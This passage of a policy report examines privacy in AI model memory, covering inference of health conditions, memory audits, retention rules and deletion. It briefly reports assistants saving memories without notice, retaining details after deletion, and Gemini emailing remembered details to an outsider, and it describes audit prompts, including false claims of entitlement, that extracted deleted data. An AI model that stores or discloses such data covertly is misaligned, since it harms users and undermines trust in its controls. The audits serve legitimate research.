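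The software's error rate would have to be very low. The best model in Xu and colleagues' sorting test missed 6 percent of the labels. If each of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT made one disclosure a week, software that missed the same share would leave 18 million of them unprotected. It would also restrict many ordinary chats needlessly if it assigned wrong labels as often as that model did. If better software couldn't reduce both kinds of error, the sympathetic explanation would look right, and companies would do better to ban particular uses of any chat than to search for the ones about health.

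OpenAI now suggests that people who want a boundary use a health project with project-only memory. This repeats the January design, so it probably misses the same conversations.

A classifier can't show whether a company will keep a limit that has become expensive. Records of why OpenAI changed the training rule would help, especially if they showed whether it had considered using volunteers. OpenAI could also get part of the answer from a trial in which it asked a random group of Health users for explicit permission to train on their conversations, then compared the resulting model with one trained under the default. If the two performed about equally well, the company would lose little by asking everyone. A binding commitment, in a contract or a settlement with a regulator, would be a harder test, because the company would have to keep it even when breaking it would be profitable.

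## What the assistant infers beyond what it is told

A compartment that followed the topic could catch everything Teresa disclosed about her health but miss what an assistant infers from it. She told ChatGPT that she takes sertraline, but not why. Doctors prescribe it mostly for depression and anxiety disorders, so an assistant could reasonably guess her diagnosis. The working design doesn't prevent this. It leaves out the diagnosis because she never gave one, but it stores the drug's name, which is most of what anyone would need to work out the diagnosis.

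The surveillance rules apply to records. A health department can give a record a purpose, remove the names from it or destroy it on a set date, and an auditor can check whether it did. But an assistant can infer something about Teresa while answering her, use it in the answer and save nothing. It can draw the same conclusion from the same facts the next time the subject comes up, so deleting the conclusion does little good while those facts remain.

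### A deleted diagnosis

Suppose that 1 percent of people have a certain condition. 80 percent of those people take a particular drug, and 0.5 percent of everyone else takes it for other reasons. (These figures are invented.) A user with the condition asks her assistant to forget the diagnosis. It does, but it still remembers that she takes the drug.

In a city of 100,000 people, 1,000 have the condition, and 800 of them take the drug. Another 495 people take it without having the condition. Of the 1,295 people who take the drug, 800 have the condition, so an assistant that knows only that a user takes it can put the probability that she has the condition at about 62 percent. If it knew nothing about her, it could put the probability at only 1 percent.

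The assistant also remembers that she once asked about a symptom she had. Half of people with the condition have this symptom, compared with 5 percent of other people. Among people taking the drug, about 400 with the condition and 25 without it have the symptom. The probability that she has the condition is now 400 out of 425, or about 94 percent.

The same sum is shorter in odds. Before the assistant knows anything, the odds that she has the condition are 1 to 99. The drug multiplies them by 160, which is 80 divided by 0.5, and the symptom multiplies them by 10:

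(1/99) × 160 × 10 ≈ 16.2

Odds of 16.2 to 1 are a probability of about 94 percent.

Multiplying like this works only if the two clues are independent, meaning that people who take the drug are no more likely than others to have the symptom, both among those with the condition and among those without it. Real clues often aren't independent. If the symptom were a side effect of the drug, it would add little evidence beyond the drug itself, and 94 percent would be too high.

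If the assistant forgot the drug too, the probability based on the symptom alone would be about 9 percent. But then it couldn't warn her about a dangerous combination of medicines, which may be the main reason she wanted it to have memory.

*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could infer deleted secrets from what remained, using five designs for an assistant's memory. The researchers planted 456 secrets in long invented conversations. For each secret, one or more messages stated it outright and about eight ordinary messages hinted at it, none of which gave it away alone. They deleted the outright statements and everything the memory system had made from them, then gave the remaining hints to a model, which recovered 85 to 99 percent of the secrets, depending on the model and the memory design.

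Only 1.8 percent of the hints were in the same session as the statement, so deleting that whole session would hardly have helped. The researchers then had a model choose ten more messages to delete for each secret. Deleting the right five or fewer would have been enough, but after the model's deletions, 39 to 76 percent of the secrets were still recoverable.

These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers designed every secret to leave hints and gave those hints to the model instead of making it find them. When the simplest memory system had to use its own search, it still recovered 57 to 60 percent of the secrets after the first deletion, a poor result for someone who had asked an assistant to forget.

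### What a model can tell from ordinary writing

A model can infer a user's traits from ordinary conversation, without planted hints. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then used Llama 3.3, an open model, to guess three traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5 percent of a person's history contained most of the information it needed to guess country and gender.

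The assistant's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that users who discussed technical subjects were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. As a result, it mistook half of the women for men and got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users. It didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over.

These traits aren't health information, but they change the starting point for a guess about health. If the condition in the invented case affected 5 percent of people of the user's age and sex instead of 1 percent, the drug alone would raise the probability to about 89 percent. If the model mistook her for a man, it might start from a figure far too low or too high, and more clues wouldn't correct the mistake.

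Llama 3.3 is also an old model by now. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer in 56 percent of a set of private peer reviews. Accuracy rose with exposure in the training data, so someone who has published nothing should be harder to identify than an academic. But a company that removed Teresa's name from a chat before sharing it couldn't assume that she would stay anonymous.

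The evidence on mental health is less settled. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from people's writing, and concludes that counting only what users state outright misses part of their exposure. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), which concerns the limits of such inferences, cites models that predicted people's answers to clinical questionnaires. Predicting those answers falls short of diagnosing someone, but it could be enough to choose which advertisements to show them.

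An assistant can also convey a conclusion without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel request for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, from which the recipient could guess that the guest has diabetes.

### What ChatGPT has written down

Two audits have examined what ChatGPT saved about real users. Both cover the older saved memories, not the picture of the user that dreaming now produces.

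Zaman and Hoque published the larger audit in September 2026, using histories from the same 1,057 people. The histories contained 179,057 conversations, running up to February 2026, and 7,051 memory entries from 766 of the users. Llama 3.3 sorted the health information into seven categories and scored the privacy risk from 1 to 5. Two people checked 200 of its decisions and accepted 94 percent.

The researchers found no user request behind 95.36 percent of the memory entries. They searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, with some allowance for misspelling. This would miss a request in Hausa or in unusual words, but such requests are unlikely to account for much of the 95 percent. When the researchers tried ChatGPT themselves, it sometimes saved something without displaying a notice.

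| Measure | Conversations | Memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Contain health information | 21.31 percent | 41.11 percent |
| High or extreme privacy risk | 3.62 percent | 3.63 percent |
| Stigmatized conditions, as a share of health items | 8.13 percent | 4.66 percent |
| Symptoms, as a share of health items | 16.02 percent | 4.31 percent |
| Named clinics, hospitals or doctors, as a share of health items | 8.57 percent | 6.45 percent |

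Zaman and Hoque's figures don't support their conclusion that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnostic information. The high-risk share is nearly the same in memory as in conversations. Stigmatized conditions, such as mental illness, sexually transmitted infections and drug use, make up a smaller share of health items in memory than in conversations. Their share of all content is nearly the same in both, at about 1.7 percent of conversations and 1.9 percent of memory entries.

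Even the apparent doubling of health information, from 21.31 to 41.11 percent, is doubtful. About 62 percent of the health items in memory are details such as age, gender or occupation, which count as health information only if they provide context for a medical question. At least 55 percent of the health items also received the lowest risk score, which the scoring instructions reserve for text with no personal health data. If we count only items with a higher score, health information appears in about 21 percent of conversations and 18 percent of memory entries.

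Under the instructions, Llama also had to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. Someone who asked how to store their mother's insulin without mentioning her might have counted as diabetic. That inference is itself unsupported, and the rule probably inflated the figures for both conversations and memory.

The audit provides better evidence that memory records temporary conditions as lasting ones. In examples the researchers altered to protect the users, a question about a cough became an entry saying that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", and treatment for opioid addiction became a permanent fact about another user. Such an entry could mislead the assistant long after the cough had gone. These examples don't show how often this happens, and the drop in the share of symptoms suggests that ChatGPT left out most passing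 complaints.

High-risk conversations were most common in Brazil, at 5.5 percent, compared with 3.2 to 3.4 percent in the other three countries. They were slightly more common among women than men. All participants knew how to export their ChatGPT data, so the sample may underrepresent people with little technical experience, who may also be less likely to check what ChatGPT has saved.

The smaller audit is more informative about inference. Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their data under the GDPR and donated it. The 2,050 memory entries came from 65 of them. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each entry with what the user had written, and checked a sample of its ratings.

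| How the entry relates to what the user wrote | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77 percent |
| Logically inferred | 14 percent |
| Weakly supported | 5 percent |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4 percent |

One user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet. GPT-4o rated this entry as logically inferred. Another user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some entries that GPT-4o rated as unsupported may have been accurate, because ChatGPT could have taken them from an uploaded file that GPT-4o didn't have.

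Dash and colleagues also describe 84 percent of the memories as directly grounded in what users said. This figure measures word overlap between each memory and a text that included earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could make a later one look well grounded. When they compared each memory only with the message that prompted it, the overlap fell to 47 percent.

Only 7 percent of the entries contained information that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, and most of those concerned health. But 52 percent described the user's state of mind, usually something the user wanted. One of the paper's examples records that a user relies on ChatGPT for advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. The entry doesn't mention an illness, but a reader could guess that the user has one.

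Georgia's staff also make inferences when they fill in Daniel's form, but the instructions define what counts as evidence and require them to distinguish "no" from "unknown". An entry reading "User likes Nirvana" looks the same whether the user said so or ChatGPT guessed. An assistant could fix this fairly easily by recording the basis for each memory.

### Clusters of HIV

Public health surveillance has its own, harder inference problem. Georgia's health department receives the genetic sequence of Daniel's virus from his drug-resistance test. HIV mutates quickly, so two people with nearly identical viruses probably belong to the same recent chain of infections. Software compares the sequences and groups the closest ones into clusters. For the clusters that concern it most, CDC has used a maximum genetic difference of half a percent.

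Daniel may have told the department nothing about his partners, but the comparison can still connect him with several other people. The department can repeat the comparison whenever a new sequence arrives, so Daniel might match nobody in 2026 and join a cluster in 2028 because someone he has never met tests positive. If the department deleted the list of clusters every night, the software could recreate it the next morning.

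Close sequences don't prove that one person infected the other, because an untested third person could have infected both. They don't show the direction of infection either. Health departments use clusters mainly to decide where to offer testing, treatment and preventive drugs, which doesn't require knowing who infected whom.

Some people living with HIV object that patients agreed to a test for drug resistance, not to an investigation of their networks. In 2022, the Presidential Advisory Council on HIV/AIDS urged CDC to revise its approach and to work with people living with HIV on a system of informed consent. The objection has merit because cluster detection reuses a test that a doctor ordered for treatment. Defenders of cluster detection can answer that it finds growing outbreaks early enough to prevent infections.

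The health department keeps the sequences and controls this inference by limiting who may compare them and what staff may do with the result. It has an advantage over an assistant because its software looks for one kind of connection, by a method that outsiders can examine, while nobody can list in advance everything an assistant might conclude about Teresa.

### When the law treats a guess as health data

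The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has interpreted sensitive data, such as health data, to include information that reveals it indirectly. Its 2022 judgment, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (case C-184/20), concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published declarations of private interests online, including partners' names. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and the court held that publishing information liable to disclose this indirectly counts as processing sensitive data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Matheson, another law firm, notes that the ruling extends to information that may reveal a person's health.

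The court applied this approach to medicines in *ND v DR* (2024) (case C-21/23). A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because customers hadn't consented to the use of their health data. Customers entered their names, delivery addresses and details of what they needed. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the court held that purchase data are health data if they allow conclusions about an identifiable person's health. This applies even to medicines sold without a prescription. Bird & Bird notes that the Advocate General, who advises the court, had recommended the opposite.

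The buyer might have wanted the medicine for someone else, but the court accepted a degree of probability. The information revealed doesn't have to be correct either. So if Gemini read Paul's email about chemotherapy and stored a note that Teresa had cancer, the company couldn't escape the rules on health data by showing that she was well.

If inferences count, it is hard to say which memories are health data. A memory that Teresa takes sertraline clearly is, but a memory that she has stopped drinking wine, asks for an aisle seat and shops for loose trousers might also let a model conclude that she is pregnant. As models get better at inference, they will be able to draw such conclusions from a wider range of ordinary facts. A company might then have to treat almost everything in its assistant's memory as health data and ask for explicit consent to all of it. Users would probably accept such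 a broad request without reading it, and the special protection for health data would become much less useful.

Washington's My Health My Data Act sets a different boundary. It defines consumer health data to include health information that a company has "derived or extrapolated" from nonhealth information, including by machine learning, and associates with a person. The state attorney general's guidance cites a retailer that assigned shoppers a pregnancy score based on their purchases. Under this approach, the wine, the seat and the trousers remain ordinary facts until the company uses them to conclude that Teresa is pregnant.

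That is a more workable boundary for an assistant, but it is harder to enforce. An investigator can find a pregnancy score stored in a database, whereas a model that only takes a probable pregnancy into account when generating a reply may leave no record of it. The act's exception for information necessary to provide a requested service could also cover many inferences, such as one needed to warn a user about a medicine.

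In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited the special protection to data that directly reveal someone's health, which would have undone much of the court's work. The Commission left this out of the published proposal but included an exception for sensitive data that end up in an AI system despite the company's efforts to keep them out. The company would have to remove any it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop the system from using them in its output or disclosing them.

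This exception would fit stray details in training data better than a memory that deliberately saves health information. In October 2026, EU member states approved a version of the changes that noyb criticized for creating loopholes for AI. Changes to the GDPR also need the European Parliament's agreement, and the court's broad interpretation applies until they become law.

### Showing, forbidding or limiting inferences

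The most obvious remedy is to let users see and correct what an assistant has inferred about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) tried this with 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. They built a tool that drew inferences from each person's chat history and linked each inference to the messages behind it. The participants rated 215 inferences about things such as their goals, habits and relationships.

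People were generally more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 gave a low rating to at least one inference. One of them was shocked that the tool had inferred she might be socially isolated. Inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74 for comfort.

Some inferences were wrong. The tool treated a detail from a job description that one participant had pasted into a chat as a fact about the participant. It inferred that another participant was interested in acting, although the chat was about a course called acting for business. When people could see the source messages, they could tell where such mistakes came from. Teresa could use the same feature to find out that Gemini had attributed Paul's cancer to her.

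The sample was small, young and familiar with AI, and the tool's inferences may differ from those ChatGPT would make. A more basic problem is that an assistant can show only the inferences it has already made and stored. If Teresa asked for everything the assistant could conclude about her health, it would have to draw those conclusions and display them on her screen.

Correcting a probability is also awkward. A statement that Teresa probably takes sertraline for depression isn't false just because she takes it for panic attacks, another common reason for prescribing it. To correct the guess, she would have to disclose what she had chosen not to say. She should be able to tell the assistant to leave the reason unknown, as Georgia's staff can on Daniel's form.

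A ban on storing inferences would go further. It would have removed up to 23 percent of the entries that Dash and colleagues studied, according to GPT-4o's ratings. It would prevent the assistant from storing a weak guess as a permanent fact, and it would keep an inference like "has depression" off a list that a partner or a hacker might read. The assistant would lose little. If Ruth asks about a painkiller, it can still infer from her medicines that her kidneys are probably damaged.

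But the ban alone would achieve little. A company that had stored no diagnoses could still run a model over everyone's memories and produce a list of users who probably have depression for an advertising campaign. A ban would also require software to distinguish paraphrases from inferences, which often differ only slightly. Monteiro and colleagues warn against banning whole categories, because people disagreed so much about inferences within the same category.

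Limits on use address this problem more directly because they apply every time the assistant draws the conclusion. An assistant might use a health inference to answer the user's own question or warn of a danger, but not to choose advertisements, set a price or tell someone else. These limits are close to what participants wanted. On average, they rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools used it to take actions. The question combined recipient and purpose, so the ratings can't show which mattered more.

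Limits on use should therefore come first among the three remedies. A ban on storing inferred diagnoses, unless the user asks for one to be kept, would be a sensible addition. The main weakness of a use limit is that an auditor can't see an inference inside a model, but the auditor can look for its effects. They could create many pairs of test accounts with identical histories, except that one account in each pair mentions sertraline, and compare the advertisements they receive. If the sertraline accounts received noticeably more advertisements for therapy or sleeping aids, the company would have to explain why. The test could reveal a pattern across thousands of advertisements, but not why Teresa saw a particular one.

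## Whether a retention period works on conversational memory

A deletion date ought to be easier to check than a limit on inference, but it is harder to apply to an assistant's memory than to a paper file, which staff keep in one place and can shred. Somebody has to choose a date for a fact that could stop being true at any time, and by that date the software may have copied the fact into a summary, a search index and a backup.

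### Four ways to end a memory

A fixed period, such as 90 days, is the simplest rule to explain and audit. But even if each kind of memory has its own period, as in the working design, the period is a guess about how long such facts stay true for people in general. Teresa, for example, may stop taking sertraline the week after the software renews its memory that she takes it.

A memory can instead expire after an event, such as a birth or the last day of a course of antibiotics. Health agencies often tie retention to events. Tasmania's one-year period for a copy of a disease notification starts when the follow-up action ends, and Oregon's 70-year period for a tuberculosis case starts at the last service. But an agency knows when a case closed because its own staff closed it, while an assistant usually learns of a birth only if the user mentions it.

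OpenAI has partly dealt with this for people who use Health in ChatGPT. Their profile lists their active conditions and current medications, and they can mark an item as no longer current or tell ChatGPT in a chat that they have stopped taking a drug. Teresa could do this on the day she stopped taking sertraline. Someone who has just had a miscarriage probably won't think of updating a profile, so an item that expires at an event also needs a fallback expiry date in case nobody reports the event.

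With automatic updating, the software rewrites memories as time passes. OpenAI's dreaming, for example, updates a planned trip to a past one. This helps with accuracy but doesn't limit how long the information is kept. "Is pregnant" might become "was pregnant in 2025", and "has gonorrhea" might become "was treated for gonorrhea in May 2025". Both will be true for the rest of Teresa's life, so updating will never remove them. A company that offers it still needs a rule for when to delete memories.

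Under decay by disuse, each memory has a score that falls from the day the user last mentioned the fact and returns to its maximum when the user mentions it again. The software stops using the memory, or deletes it, when the score gets too low. Nobody has to write a schedule or wait for an event, and many things that matter to people come up repeatedly. The method works badly for medical facts, though, because people often mention the most important ones only once.

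### An allergy mentioned once

A simple version of the score uses the forgetting curve from psychology:

score = e^(−t/S)

Here *t* is the number of days since the last mention, *S* sets how slowly the memory fades, and *e* is about 2.718. The score is 1 on the day of a mention. If *S* is 30 days, it falls to 0.37 after 30 days, 0.05 after 90 and 0.0025 after 180.

Teresa mentioned her penicillin allergy in March 2025, before a tooth extraction. If she didn't mention it again, that memory's score would be about 0.0025 in September. Suppose she also orders pizza every week and always asks for mushrooms. The memory of her topping is never more than seven days old, so its score never falls below 0.79, more than 300 times the allergy's score in September. If she gets a throat infection that month and asks about antibiotics, the software may have deleted her allergy even though it still has her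 pizza topping.

Giving medical facts extra weight doesn't help much. Multiplying the allergy's score by ten would raise it only to 0.025. A larger *S* would help, but it would have to be about 13 years to keep the allergy above a cutoff of 0.05 for 40 years. If the software used that *S* for everything, it would also keep the gonorrhea record for decades. The company could choose a long *S* for allergies and a short one for infections, which would work, but that would be a retention schedule with *S* in place of the period.

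Disuse is a poor reason to delete a memory, but software can reasonably use decay to rank which memories the model sees first. This is much safer because a search for "amoxicillin" could still find the allergy, however low its score.

### Forgetting too early or too late

In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user objects that automatic summaries can't preserve detailed instructions that people deliberately saved. The complaint concerns writing standards and work procedures, but a summary could lose a drug allergy in the same way. OpenAI advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT always to remember, because ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail of past chats. Ruth should probably save a note about her kidney disease this way and not rely on ChatGPT to pick it up from conversation.

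For facts that change, a company could estimate a retention period from how quickly they change and how harmful it is to act on a false memory or to lack a true one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 percent of the people taking a certain drug stop each month. Six months after mentioning the drug, about 74 percent of them are still taking it, and after two years about 29 percent are. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the software should drop the memory once it is more likely false than true, after about 14 months. If lacking a true memory is four times as harmful, the software should wait until the chance that the memory is true falls to 20 percent, after about 31 months.

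This calculation leaves out the risk that somebody else sees the memory, which is a reason for a shorter period. It also assumes that the assistant acts on what it remembers without asking. An assistant that has forgotten Teresa's allergy is in the same position as one talking to a new user, and a good assistant would ask a new user about allergies before discussing antibiotics. Answering would take her a few seconds. An assistant with an outdated memory may not ask, because it already has an answer stored.

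An assistant that reliably asked before giving risky advice could safely forget much sooner. None of the memory tests described so far measures how reliably assistants ask. Until someone shows that they ask reliably, it seems wiser to keep permanent medical facts for people who want them kept, and to forget temporary ones early.

### How 90 days becomes 287

A 90-day retention period can also keep a memory for much longer than 90 days. Suppose a company keeps each memory for 90 days after the user last mentions the fact. If Teresa mentions sertraline on days 0, 80 and 160, the company keeps that memory until day 250.

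1. The mention on day 80 moves the expiry date from day 90 to day 170.
2. The mention on day 160 moves it to day 250.
3. The software removes expired memories only when it rebuilds its picture of her, once a week. If it ran just before the memory expired, it may use the memory until day 257.
4. The company then takes up to 30 days to delete the memory from its systems, which ends on day 287.

160 + 90 + 7 + 30 = 287

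This is the longest case under these rules, because it assumes that every mention restarts the period and that the weekly run and the deletion both take the maximum time. The 30 days match what OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves for deleting a chat, but the weekly run is hypothetical. A daily run, like that of Claude's older memory, would reduce the total to 281 days. If Teresa never mentioned the drug again after day 0, the memory would last at most 127 days.

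The calculation also assumes that the software doesn't write the memory again. If her three chats are still in her history on day 257, the same process that drops the memory could read them and recreate it. To prevent this, the company would have to delete the chats at the same time or exclude them from the process.

Regular mentions would preserve the memory indefinitely, even if they no longer showed that Teresa was taking the drug. "I stopped taking sertraline" would count as a mention, and if the software also counted the assistant's replies, the assistant could extend the retention period by bringing up the drug itself. A better rule would restart the period only when the user indicates that the fact is still true, and would have the software ask within a year. The company should also publish the longest total retention time, because most people who read "90 days" would not expect 287.

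### Following one deletion

Suppose Teresa wants to remove the reply in which ChatGPT quoted her sertraline prescription from her connected medical records. If she disconnects the records, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but the reply stays in her chat history until she deletes that chat. Similarly, OpenAI says that content ChatGPT has drawn from an uploaded file into a conversation remains accessible for the life of that conversation.

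Next, she deletes the chat. It disappears from her account at once. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it and separated it from her account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons, such as a court order.

Any saved memory ChatGPT made from the chat can survive both steps. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) describes this gap, but its headline suggests that the memory summary lasts for 30 more days. OpenAI's 30 days apply to logs of saved memories the user has deleted, and a saved memory the user overlooks has no time limit. If Teresa also turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to her chat history, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but her saved memories remain.

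OpenAI can't take back a copy that has left the company. If Teresa had used a customized version of ChatGPT that sent her question to an outside service, that service could keep it for longer than 30 days under its own policy.

Tasmania's case summaries also outlive the notifications behind them, but they have a period of their own. A saved memory has none.

Claude's older memory handled this better. When a user deleted a chat, Anthropic removed its contents from the synthesized memory within 24 hours. The new version doesn't do this. Anthropic cut the connection between a memory and its source at the same time as it made its default for health stricter. There may be a practical reason, since one memory can draw on several chats. The software could handle that by recording every source and removing the memory once the user has deleted them all.

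### The periods at three companies

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers personal Claude accounts. Google lists Gemini's retention periods in its privacy notice, and a general Google policy describes how long deletion takes across Google's services.

| What happens to the data | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat that the user leaves alone | Kept until deleted | No fixed period | Deleted after 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
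| Time to erase a chat after the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Usually about two months, and up to six months in backups |
| Copies with a longer period | De-identified chats; no period given | De-identified training data, up to 5 years; feedback, 5 years | Chats seen by human reviewers, up to 3 years |
| Copies kept for safety or legal reasons | As long as required | Chats that break the rules, up to 2 years; safety scores, up to 7 years | As long as necessary |

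Of the three companies, only Google sets an automatic end date for ordinary chats. Its 18-month limit is long, but it is a real retention schedule. Google also allows the most time for erasing chats, partly because that time may include up to a month for recovering something a user deleted by mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic may keep backups too, but their 30-day periods cover deletion from their systems generally.

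Google distinguishes between ceasing to use data and erasing them. It aims to remove deleted data from view immediately, and says that they may then no longer be used to personalize the user's experience. The remaining weeks are for erasing the data from storage. Teresa would mostly notice when Google stops using her data, because that determines whether the assistant can mention her gonorrhea tomorrow. Erasure matters if somebody breaks into the servers.

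Google's immediate stop has gaps, however. If Teresa deletes Paul's email about his chemotherapy from Gmail, Gemini may not reflect the deletion for days. Deleting a Gemini chat that she has shared doesn't delete its public link. And if a human reviewer has read a chat, Google separates it from her account and then keeps it for up to three years, even if she deletes it.

Some of these limits are also minimums, as in many archives schedules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all inputs to and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform to check for dangerous use. A hospital couldn't have its questions to these models erased the same day.

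### What a trained model keeps

If a company trained a model on Teresa's chat before she deleted it, none of these periods applies to whatever the model learned. Anthropic tells users that it won't use a deleted chat for future training, but that their data will remain in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way.

The company can delete a saved memory, but it can't find and delete what the model learned from Teresa's chat, because the information about her infection isn't stored in any particular group of the model's numbers. Training a new model from scratch without her chat would be sure to remove its influence, but no company would go to that expense for one user. Dividing the training data among several smaller models would reduce the amount of retraining, though a general assistant built this way would probably perform worse.

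Machine unlearning is a cheaper way to try to remove information from a model. The company trains the finished model a little further, or edits some of its numbers. This can stop the model from giving the information when somebody asks for it. It is much harder to establish that the information is gone, because the model may still produce it when the question is worded differently, or relearn it quickly from related text. Jarin and colleagues, citing work that includes a 2025 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describe reliable removal as an open challenge. They also quote a warning in draft guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, that correction or erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model".

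A company can also filter the model's replies, which hides the information from users and leaves the model as it was.

The risk to Teresa is smaller than it may sound, because models are much more likely to reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data than a remark that appeared once. A saved memory, by contrast, goes into the prompt word for word with her account attached. But she can undo a saved memory, whereas anything a model has learned about her lasts at least until the company retires that model. The dependable way to limit this is to keep health conversations out of training, so OpenAI's November decision to allow some in is harder to reverse than any of its changes to memory.

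### An audit of five assistants

FORGETMENOT, the audit in which Gemini emailed remembered details to an outsider, also tested what happens after a user deletes everything. Jarin and colleagues invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, from blood type to criminal record. They chose rare values where they could, so an assistant would be unlikely to guess them. Then they used free accounts to share the details with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika.

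In one version of the test, the details came up in ordinary requests for help, and the invented user never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other, the user pasted in a document or an email that contained phrases such as "remember this", then asked for help with the text. The researchers later deleted the chats and tested which details the assistant could still produce. In a further test, they deleted its memory as well and waited 48 hours before asking. Some questions were direct. In others, the researchers tried to draw out a detail by setting a task that required it, asking the assistant to finish an urgent sentence, or claiming to be entitled to the information.

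Deleting only the chats left many details behind. After the ordinary conversations, ChatGPT's list of saved memories showed 33 of the 83 details, but direct questions revealed 59. A user who deleted every entry on the list would have missed at least 26 details that ChatGPT could still produce. Claude's list, by contrast, showed 21 details, the same number that direct questions revealed.

The table gives the share of answers to direct questions that revealed the right detail.

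| Assistant | Ordinary chats: only chats deleted | Ordinary chats: memory deleted too | Pasted text: only chats deleted | Pasted text: memory deleted too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 percent | 26.7 percent | 45.5 percent | 28.3 percent |
| Gemini | 10.3 percent | 0.0 percent | 21.4 percent | 7.9 percent |
| Copilot | 24.8 percent | 23.8 percent | 33.3 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Claude | 10.1 percent | 0.6 percent | 19.4 percent | 5.0 percent |

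After full deletion, 12 to 18 percent of Replika's answers still revealed something, depending on the test. Despite Gemini's zero, 2.9 percent of its answers to the indirect questions revealed a detail.

The information the chatbots returned was often sensitive. ChatGPT still mentioned an invented user's ulcerative colitis, drug use and estrangement from their parents. Replika revealed mental health details in about 69 percent of the relevant answers after ordinary chats, and in all of them after the pasted text.

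Jarin and colleagues conclude that the deletion controls are unreliable. This fairly describes what a user would experience two days after deleting everything. But the audit can't show that any company broke its published limits, because 48 hours is well within the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic allow and the two months that Google allows. Copilot's results look more like a delay than a permanent failure. Deleting its memory made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after the pasted text, as might happen if the deletion had finished only in the second case.

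ChatGPT's results may have another explanation. The researchers report deleting its chats and saved memories, but they don't mention the separate memory summary. The details may have survived there because nobody cleared it. That would still be a problem, since most people who had deleted every chat and saved memory would think they had deleted everything.

Some of the right answers may also have been guesses. An assistant can sometimes guess a relationship status or the number of people in a household, though it is very unlikely to guess ulcerative colitis. The audit had no control account (one that had never received the details), so it is unknown how much of the 26.7 percent was luck.

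The assistants have changed since the researchers collected their data in June and July 2026. OpenAI was extending its new memory to free users at the time, and reports of Claude's replacement memory appeared only in late August. The figures are therefore good evidence that deletion can fail in this way, but weaker evidence of how often it fails now.

### Proving that something is gone

Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require "functional deletion", meaning an assistant can no longer retrieve deleted information or use it in later answers and actions. They also want companies to disclose everything about a user that can influence an assistant's behavior. This aim is sensible because it concerns what the assistant does and covers copies that users can't see. It would not cover backups, which don't influence answers but can still leak.

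An auditor could not prove functional deletion just by asking an assistant directly for the information. When the researchers asked Copilot directly for a user's birth date, its reply was that it had none, but an indirect question produced the date. The auditor would need several kinds of question, and a control account to measure how often an assistant guesses correctly. The auditor would also have to repeat the test after the company's deadline had passed, so that a delay in deletion could not explain any information that remained.

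If the assistant doesn't reveal the detail in any of *n* independent tests, the true rate at which it does so could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. For 300 tests, that limit is about 1 percent. The auditor could lower it by running more tests but could never bring it to zero.

For the rest, the auditor needs access to the company's systems. If the software had recorded the source of every summary and index entry, the company could trace every copy from the original chat. Those records are nearly impossible to reconstruct years later. For backups, the company could encrypt each user's memories with a separate key and destroy the key when the period ends. This makes the memories in the backup unreadable, but only if every copy of the key is gone and no unencrypted version exists elsewhere.

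The auditor would also need a disposal log like the one in the working design, and existing logs are a poor substitute. On its plans for businesses, Anthropic logs when an owner turns memory on or off for the whole organization, but not when a member edits a memory, so an employer couldn't use that log to prove that an employee had deleted a memory about a patient. OpenAI keeps logs of deleted memories for 30 days for safety and debugging, so most auditors would arrive too late to see them.

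A user could get a receipt based on the same records that leaves out the memory's content. If Teresa deleted a memory on October 3, 2026, the receipt might show that the assistant stopped using item 4127 that day, that the company erased it from its main systems by November 2, and that the last backup expires on April 3, 2027. It should also list what the company did not remove, such as a copy a reviewer read in August or a model the company trained in September.

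## Whether the limits hold when courts, police or other agencies want the data

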